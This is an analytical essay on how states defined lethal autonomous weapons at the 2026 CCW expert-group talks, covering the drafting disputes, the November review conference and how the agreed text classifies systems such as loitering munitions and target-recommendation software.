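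The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, and a clause on mission parameters seems to have survived. A few hours earlier, according to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye's delegate had said that her government understood paragraph 36(d) not to rule out autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human has already authorised, including functions for navigation and self-protection. This reservation would make little sense unless the paragraph limited weapons to those parameters. But the delegate did not mention learning, so her statement does not settle whether the words on real-time machine learning also survived. At a preparatory meeting the following week, Austria complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference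 of the High Contracting Parties*.

The clause would not bind anyone yet, even with the words on learning intact. Türkiye accepted the report on the understanding that it created no new legal obligations. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reported that in November the review conference gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. The ICRC called for a binding ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons. To apply such a ban to weapons that learn in use, states would have to agree on how much a weapon's behaviour may differ from its test results before it counts as unpredictable.

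## Which weapons count as autonomous

Before states can ban or restrict autonomous weapons, they have to agree on which weapons these are. The CCW expert group adopted its first common definition in September 2026, in the last hours of a three-year mandate. The definition is not binding, but the United States and Russia joined the consensus on it, along with states that want a treaty. The delegates had argued over individual words, many of which determine whether the definition covers a particular kind of weapon.

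### The December 2025 draft

The GGE on LAWS draft of 18 December 2025 consists of one main sentence and three qualifications. The main sentence describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a "functionally integrated combination" of at least one weapon with other technical parts. Together they must be able to identify a target, select it and engage it, while no human operator intervenes in these tasks.

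The draft's opening words allow the parts of one weapon system to be in different places. A radar on one ship, a computer on another and a launcher on a third count as one system if they function together, even if none of them could do the same work alone. In the group's final session, the United States wanted different words for "functionally integrated". According to the United Nations transcript, New Zealand was flexible about the wording as long as it covered parts that operate together to perform the three tasks.

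The word "and" between the three tasks excludes many weapons, because a weapon must perform all three to count as autonomous. The American definition also uses "and", but for only two tasks, selecting and engaging. Taddeo and Blanchard's definition uses "or", so one task is enough. If each of the three tasks can be done by a person or by the machine, there are eight ways to divide the work, and each definition covers a different number of them.

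| What the machine must do without a person | Divisions covered, out of 8 | A weapon that this wording adds |
|---|---|---|
| Identify, select and engage | 1 | A munition that hunts for radars |
| Select and engage | 2 | A munition that picks one of ten vehicles a person has identified as tanks |
| Engage, and either identify or select | 3 | A ship's gun that finds a missile and waits for consent to fire |
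| Identify, select or engage | 7 | A missile that homes on an aircraft its pilot has chosen |

If a definition joins the three tasks with "or", almost every guided missile would be an autonomous weapon, and a ban would be hopeless. Joining them with "and" lets a force keep a weapon outside the definition by giving one task to a person, even if that person does it badly. The December draft uses the narrowest of these wordings.

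The draft's closing words address Israel's 2018 argument that humans always make the decisions. People do intervene in every weapon at some stage, if only by building and launching it. Under the draft, only an intervention by an operator during the three tasks counts, which excludes an engineer who wrote the target profile years earlier.

Under one of the qualifications, a weapon can still count as autonomous if a human operator has set the parameters of its target profile. Without it, a state could argue that its Harpy is not autonomous because a person decided which radar signals it would attack. Another qualification lets states change the description later and exclude "certain types of systems", which makes it easier for governments that own mines or missile defences to accept a broad description for now.

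Ireland's delegate thought it futile to look for a watertight definition before negotiations had started. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, had made a similar argument in September 2025. It wanted states to keep the scope wide when discussing bans and duties, and to leave the exact definition to treaty negotiations. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has another reason for including older weapons. In the introduction to *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2021), it argues that experience with existing weapons can show where to limit autonomy and what kind of human control is necessary.

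### The dispute over "lethal"

The remaining qualification is the word "lethal", which appears in the group's name and mandate. A Harpy that destroys an unattended radar kills nobody, so a literal reader might say it is not lethal. Stop Killer Robots wanted to drop the word. Panama's delegate said the word has no basis in the law of war, which protects civilians from injury as well as death and protects their property. South Korea's delegate wanted to keep the word, in its plain meaning, as an important part of the mandate.

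In September 2025 the chair proposed defining "lethal" as having the capacity to cause death to a person. By the end of that week, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, the draft stated only that the possibility of using a weapon without loss of life did not exclude it from the description. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025) lists revisions of this part of the text on 3 and 4 September. The December draft does not define "lethal" either, but it gives examples of non-lethal use, such as destroying objects or causing injury.

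The question came up again in the final session, which began on 31 August 2026. South Korea proposed adding "with lethal force" or "causing death to a person" to the main sentence. Ireland objected that this would upset a careful balance. New Zealand's delegate pointed out that if the main sentence mentioned lethality, states would also have to record that this referred to what the weapon is capable of, because otherwise the sentence would contradict the clause on non-lethal use.

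### An exception for targets that people choose

By then the clause on target parameters had a second sentence, which excluded some weapons whose targets people have determined. Germany's delegate mentioned concerns that excluding fire-and-forget systems, which need no guidance from a person after launch, would make the definition too narrow. Ireland called the new sentence a loophole, arguing that an operator's assessment of a target loses value the longer the weapon operates and the further it travels. Brazil suggested referring to the time and circumstances of the attack, and several delegations supported this.

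Delegates also disagreed about where to put the word "specific". The chair proposed "specific group of targets". Bangladesh's delegate feared that this wording would let a weapon choose individual targets within a broader category, and preferred "group of specific targets", which would mean a human had determined each one. The ICRC, Panama and Colombia also favoured that order. South Korea agreed with the chair that this order would make "specific" redundant, and Spain thought the text was clear enough without a second "specific".

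The difference matters for weapons that release smaller weapons. CNAS (2021) describes a version of the American Army Tactical Missile System that would have carried six submunitions up to 190 miles. Each submunition could search for and attack armoured vehicles by itself. The United States never fielded this version. If an officer had fired it at a column of twenty tanks, the column would have been a specific group, but the submunitions would have selected which six tanks to hit. Under Bangladesh's wording, the officer would have had to determine each of the twenty tanks as a target, which is much harder at that distance.

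According to the United Nations transcript of the 3 September sitting, the chair circulated his revised draft and asked delegations not to discuss paragraph 25, which contained the definition, because he was still thinking about it.

### The text of September 2026

The definition in the final report, as Lundgren and Wood quote it, covers systems "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target". The engagement must happen "in a way that results in loss of life" and "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The loss-of-life condition is close to what South Korea had asked for, and the United States suggested the words "human being".

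The group's official adoption date is 4 September, but Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the meeting ended in the early hours of the 5th. The dates probably differ because the chair had proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic custom that lets a meeting run past its last day.

A few hours before the adoption, the chair put on record how the group understood the paragraph. The United Nations transcript is automatic and unofficial, but his main points are clear. He said that the words "is capable of" apply to everything that follows them, including the loss of life. A system's intended purpose and primary function do not matter, and the group had considered proposals to include such criteria but not adopted them. A weapon that can kill therefore counts even when a force uses it only against empty buildings.

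He also explained that, under the exception for chosen targets, a specific group is one that the people who plan, decide on or carry out the attack have determined themselves, such as a formation they have identified. The exception does not apply if they have set only a category and the system decides which objects in it to attack. The American directive draws nearly the same line between a particular formation of tanks and a model of tank. A U.S. Senate bill defines semi-autonomous weapons in almost the same words as the directive.

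Lundgren and Wood object that the agreed definition is far too broad, because many systems built only to destroy objects can also kill people, for example when debris from an intercepted missile falls on a town. They are right that a condition about the capability to cause loss of life excludes very little. But this may be an advantage, because if the condition excluded weapons built to destroy objects, a state could avoid the rules by calling a weapon anti-materiel, even though a target such as a radar station usually has people in it.

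The definition stayed broad, but the rules attached to it became weaker. Human Rights Watch reports that Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. The final report drops the December draft's references to the design and development of these weapons and to ethical considerations. It also omits the requirements of predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The ICRC (2026) had asked states to keep these requirements because, together with a ban on weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit, they put the law against indiscriminate attacks into practice.

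The chair had already removed a paragraph on manufacturing and related matters on 3 September. He explained that some states would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, and that "should" might weaken duties states already have. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* quotes the director of Stop Killer Robots as saying that states substantially diluted three years of work in the last hours. Governments can probably accept a broad definition more easily when less depends on it, so the broad definition and the dilution may be connected.

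### The review conference

The expert group recommended that the CCW's review conference, on 16–20 November 2026, endorse its text and decide how the work should continue. States disagreed about the next step at a preparatory meeting in September. Austria wanted a mandate to negotiate a protocol and said that more discussion would solve nothing, according to the United Nations transcript. Russia wanted the group to remain a forum for discussion. It saw no convincing case for new restrictions and thought that states should decide for themselves how to control these weapons. The UK and China asked for a new mandate that everyone could accept. Türkiye had said before the group adopted its report that the work should not be a step towards a binding treaty.

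Before the conference, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on a legally binding instrument. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which draws on Reuters, reports that around 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal. In September, Human Rights Watch had counted 76 states in favour of negotiations. Seventy of them were parties to the CCW, about 55 per cent of its 128 members. The CCW decides by consensus, so a single member can block a new measure even if a majority supports it.

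The compromise extended the talks by two years and left open whether any instrument would be legally binding. NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026) notes that the decision creates no new restrictions. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a significant achievement but acknowledged that it fell short of the secretary-general's hopes. The definition could still change during those two years because paragraph 25 leaves room for future understandings.

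### Seven systems

The table applies the three views of autonomy and the agreed text to seven systems. The first column of verdicts uses Taddeo and Blanchard's definition, plus the requirement that feedback guides the machine's changes of state. The second is based on whether a trained operator, with the information normally available at launch, understands how the system arrives at its targets. The third is based on whether the system selects and engages targets without a person once somebody has activated it.

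| System | Property of the machine | User's understanding | Task | Agreed text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmine | No: it changes only when something presses on it | No: the mechanism is obvious | Yes: nobody chooses the victim | Unclear: a pressure plate may not "identify" anything |
| Close-in defensive gun | Yes: it keeps correcting its tracks | No: the crew knows its criteria | Yes in automatic mode, no when it waits for consent | Yes in both modes: it is capable of firing by itself |
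| Radar-seeking loitering munition | Yes: it searches and corrects its course | No: its rule is simple, though its target is unknown | Yes: it picks the radar | Yes: people set only a category |
| Drone that completes an attack on a target its operator chose | Yes: it follows and attacks without help | Depends on the tracking software | No: a person selected the target | Probably no: the exception for chosen targets applies |
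| Remotely piloted drone | No: the pilot identifies, selects and fires | No: the pilot knows why it attacks | No | No |
| Target-recommendation software | No: by itself it exerts no force | Yes, if the user cannot tell why it lists a target | No, if approval counts as selection | No, if approval counts as intervention |
| Munition that learns in use | Yes: it changes its state and perhaps its rules | Yes: the operator cannot know its current rule | Yes | Yes: it would count without the learning too |

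Everyone agrees on how to classify only two systems. They exclude the remotely piloted drone and include the munition that learns in use, though for different reasons. The agreed text covers the learning munition because it can find and attack targets on its own, so any special rule for learning would have to be in another clause.

Whether a landmine counts as autonomous depends on what "identify" means. A mine that explodes under any load between two limits distinguishes a person from a lorry, which might count as identifying in a minimal sense, but a lawyer could also say that the mine reacts to weight and identifies nothing. The question has little practical importance for landmines, because the CCW already has a protocol on mines and states can still exclude certain types of weapon. It matters more for sea mines and other devices that compare a ship's sound or magnetic field with a stored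 pattern, which identify targets in much the same way as the Harpy does.

On the task view, the gun moves in and out of the category when the crew changes its mode, whereas under the agreed text it stays in, because it keeps the ability to fire by itself in both modes. TechSpot describes a harder case, the Bullfrog, a machine-gun turret that the US Marine Corps has selected for its vehicle-mounted air defence. The turret detects, identifies and tracks targets by itself, then presents them to an operator, who its maker says has to give the command to fire.

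The chair's understanding leaves unclear whether the Bullfrog is already capable of engaging targets alone if engineers could remove that step by changing a line of software. On a wide reading it is, but so is nearly any armed drone with a camera, since somebody could write the software for it. On a narrow reading, only the functions installed today count, and a force could wait until a war began to install the missing one. A reasonable middle course would be to count any function that the force's own crews could switch on without new development or testing.

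Stop Killer Robots' *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2022) accepts that weapons which apply force in response to sensors have existed for years. Most were defensive, often stood in a fixed place near their operators and had fixed target profiles. The campaign is concerned that newer weapons cover larger areas for longer, with target profiles that may be more complex or may change. None of the table's four columns measures area, duration or target profile. The ship's gun and the Harpy get the same verdict in three of them, although the gun protects one ship and the Harpy searches a whole region.

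### The drone whose operator chose the target

The attack drone described earlier follows a lorry that its operator has marked and hits it even if jamming cuts the radio link. It is an autonomous weapon under Taddeo and Blanchard's definition, because it can attack without intervention, but not under the task view, because a person decided what to attack. The task view is better here, because the law requires somebody to check that the lorry is a lawful target, and the operator did so before the drone took over.

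Sari (2026) divides the legal duty to verify a target into gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding whether the target is lawful, and picking out the individual person or object. The duty concerns the actual thing under attack, so the user cannot complete it when activating a weapon that has yet to find its target. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* makes the same point with a rocket launcher. A user can know that rocket launchers are lawful targets without knowing whether the object in front of the sensor is a launcher or an ice-cream van. This helps to explain the difference between the drone, whose operator has looked at the lorry, and the Harpy, whose crew has approved only a category of target.

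Ireland's objection about time and distance also applies to the drone. Suppose that it loses sight of the lorry behind a hill and then looks for it again. A lorry moving at speed *v* can be anywhere within a circle of radius *vt* after time *t*. If there are *d* similar lorries per square kilometre, the number of others that the drone could mistake for it is on average

*N* = *d* × π(*vt*)²

If the lorry moves at 40 kilometres an hour and there is one similar lorry for every ten square kilometres, *N* is about 0.14 after one minute and about 14 after ten. Making the delay ten times as long therefore makes the number of possible mistakes a hundred times as large. These are rough upper figures, because roads and hills would restrict the lorry's movement. After one minute the drone is very likely still attacking the operator's lorry, but after ten it may be attacking any lorry that looks similar,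 in which case the operator has in effect chosen only a category of target.

An exception for chosen targets therefore needs a limit on how long the choice remains valid. Brazil's proposal would have partly met this need. A drafter could also require the drone to break off its attack if it loses its target for longer than a set time, and inspectors could test whether it does.

The exception is also hard to reconcile with the words "is capable of". Suppose the same drone has a second mode in which it searches for lorries by itself. In that mode it is an autonomous weapon under the main sentence, but the exception seems to apply when an operator marks a lorry for it. Either the drone counts in both modes because it has the capability, or its status depends on the mode in use. The chair's remark that any system with the capability is included whenever a force uses it favours the first answer,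 though he was discussing lethality. The first answer is also safer, because an outsider who examines the drone can find the second mode but cannot tell which mode its operator used. New Zealand's delegate asked for a narrow reading of the exception, under which the weapons and uses it covers would still be subject to other relevant safeguards.

### Software that recommends targets

The recommendation software is harder to classify than it first seems, even though it has no warhead and a person approves each strike. In the earlier example, the officer approved fifty targets in two minutes, or 2.4 seconds each. That is long enough to confirm that there is a target on the screen, but not to check the phone records, images or movements that led the software to list it. If the software uses a learned model, he might not understand why it listed a target even if he had a whole day to study it.

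The officer knows which building he is about to strike, so in Sari's terms somebody has picked out the individual target. But the software has gathered most of the information, and perhaps nobody has assessed its reliability. The Harpy's crew, by contrast, may understand the sensor very well but does not know which radar the weapon will find.

This is the best case for the view that autonomy depends on the user's understanding. The officer's approval looks the same in the log whether or not he understood what he approved, but it is a decision rather than a formality only if he did. A defender of the task view can reply that selecting a target requires being able to reject it for a reason, so an officer who cannot do that has not selected it. This reply seems right, but it makes the task view depend on the user's understanding too, at least for target selection.

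A force could measure how much an officer's review improves the selection of targets. Suppose five of the fifty targets are wrong. If he rejects ten at random, he will on average approve 40, of which four are wrong, so the error rate stays at 10 per cent. If he can assess the targets, he might reject four wrong ones and one right one, leaving 45, of which one is wrong. The error rate would then fall to about 2 per cent. In an exercise, trainers could plant false targets in the list and see whether he rejects them more often than real ones. If he doesn't, his review doesn't make the selection more accurate, however many targets he rejects.

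The agreed text has no such test. Any approval seems to count as an intervention by a human operator, so the software and the missiles it supplies stay outside the definition. The December draft called on states to reduce automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. That bias affects people who, like the officer, decide whether to accept a machine's output. But the measure applied only to lethal autonomous weapon systems, so it covered the supervised gun and left out the software, where a person's judgement is supposed to be the main safeguard.

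One remedy is to treat the software, the officer and the missiles as a single system and call it autonomous when the approval fails a test like the one above. Another is to keep the definition and write a separate rule for approvals that requires a minimum time, access to the evidence and regular exercises with planted errors. The separate rule is better because it applies to every officer who approves targets, whatever the weapon is called, and does not make a weapon's status depend on how tired an officer was.

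### What a definition changes

Whether autonomous weapons already exist depends on the definition. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) described lethal autonomous weapons in March as not yet in widespread development. In September, Human Rights Watch wrote of growing reports that forces were already using autonomous weapons on the battlefield. Under the text that states had just agreed on, ships' guns with an automatic mode count as autonomous weapons, and navies have had those for decades. All three statements can be true because they are about different sets of weapons, so they don't show that the technology appeared between March and September.

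A definition also determines what a government or company has promised. The Pentagon's directive bans no weapons. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) reports that at the March session in Geneva, the United States resisted fixed thresholds for human control that could constrain military operations. Any firm limit on autonomous weapons in the United States would therefore have to come from elsewhere, such as a law or a supplier's contract.

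In early 2026 the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic disagreed over whether the military could use the company's models in "fully autonomous weapons". The Pentagon's directive defines autonomous, supervised and semi-autonomous weapons, but not "fully autonomous" ones. If the term means weapons with the human out of the loop, a limit on them would cover the Harpy and the landmine but not a ship's gun that a supervisor can switch off. Under the old British definition, the limit would cover no existing weapon. If "fully autonomous" means the same as "autonomous" in the directive, the limit would cover the gun as well.

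None of these meanings covers the recommendation software, as long as an officer approves its list. Yet a language model is presumably more useful for sorting reports and suggesting targets than for steering a missile. A supplier that wanted to keep its model from choosing whom to kill would have to set terms for the approval itself. The contract could, for example, prohibit any strike based on the model's output unless a named person has examined the evidence for that target and was free to reject it. The military might well refuse such a term, but proposing it would make the disagreement explicit.
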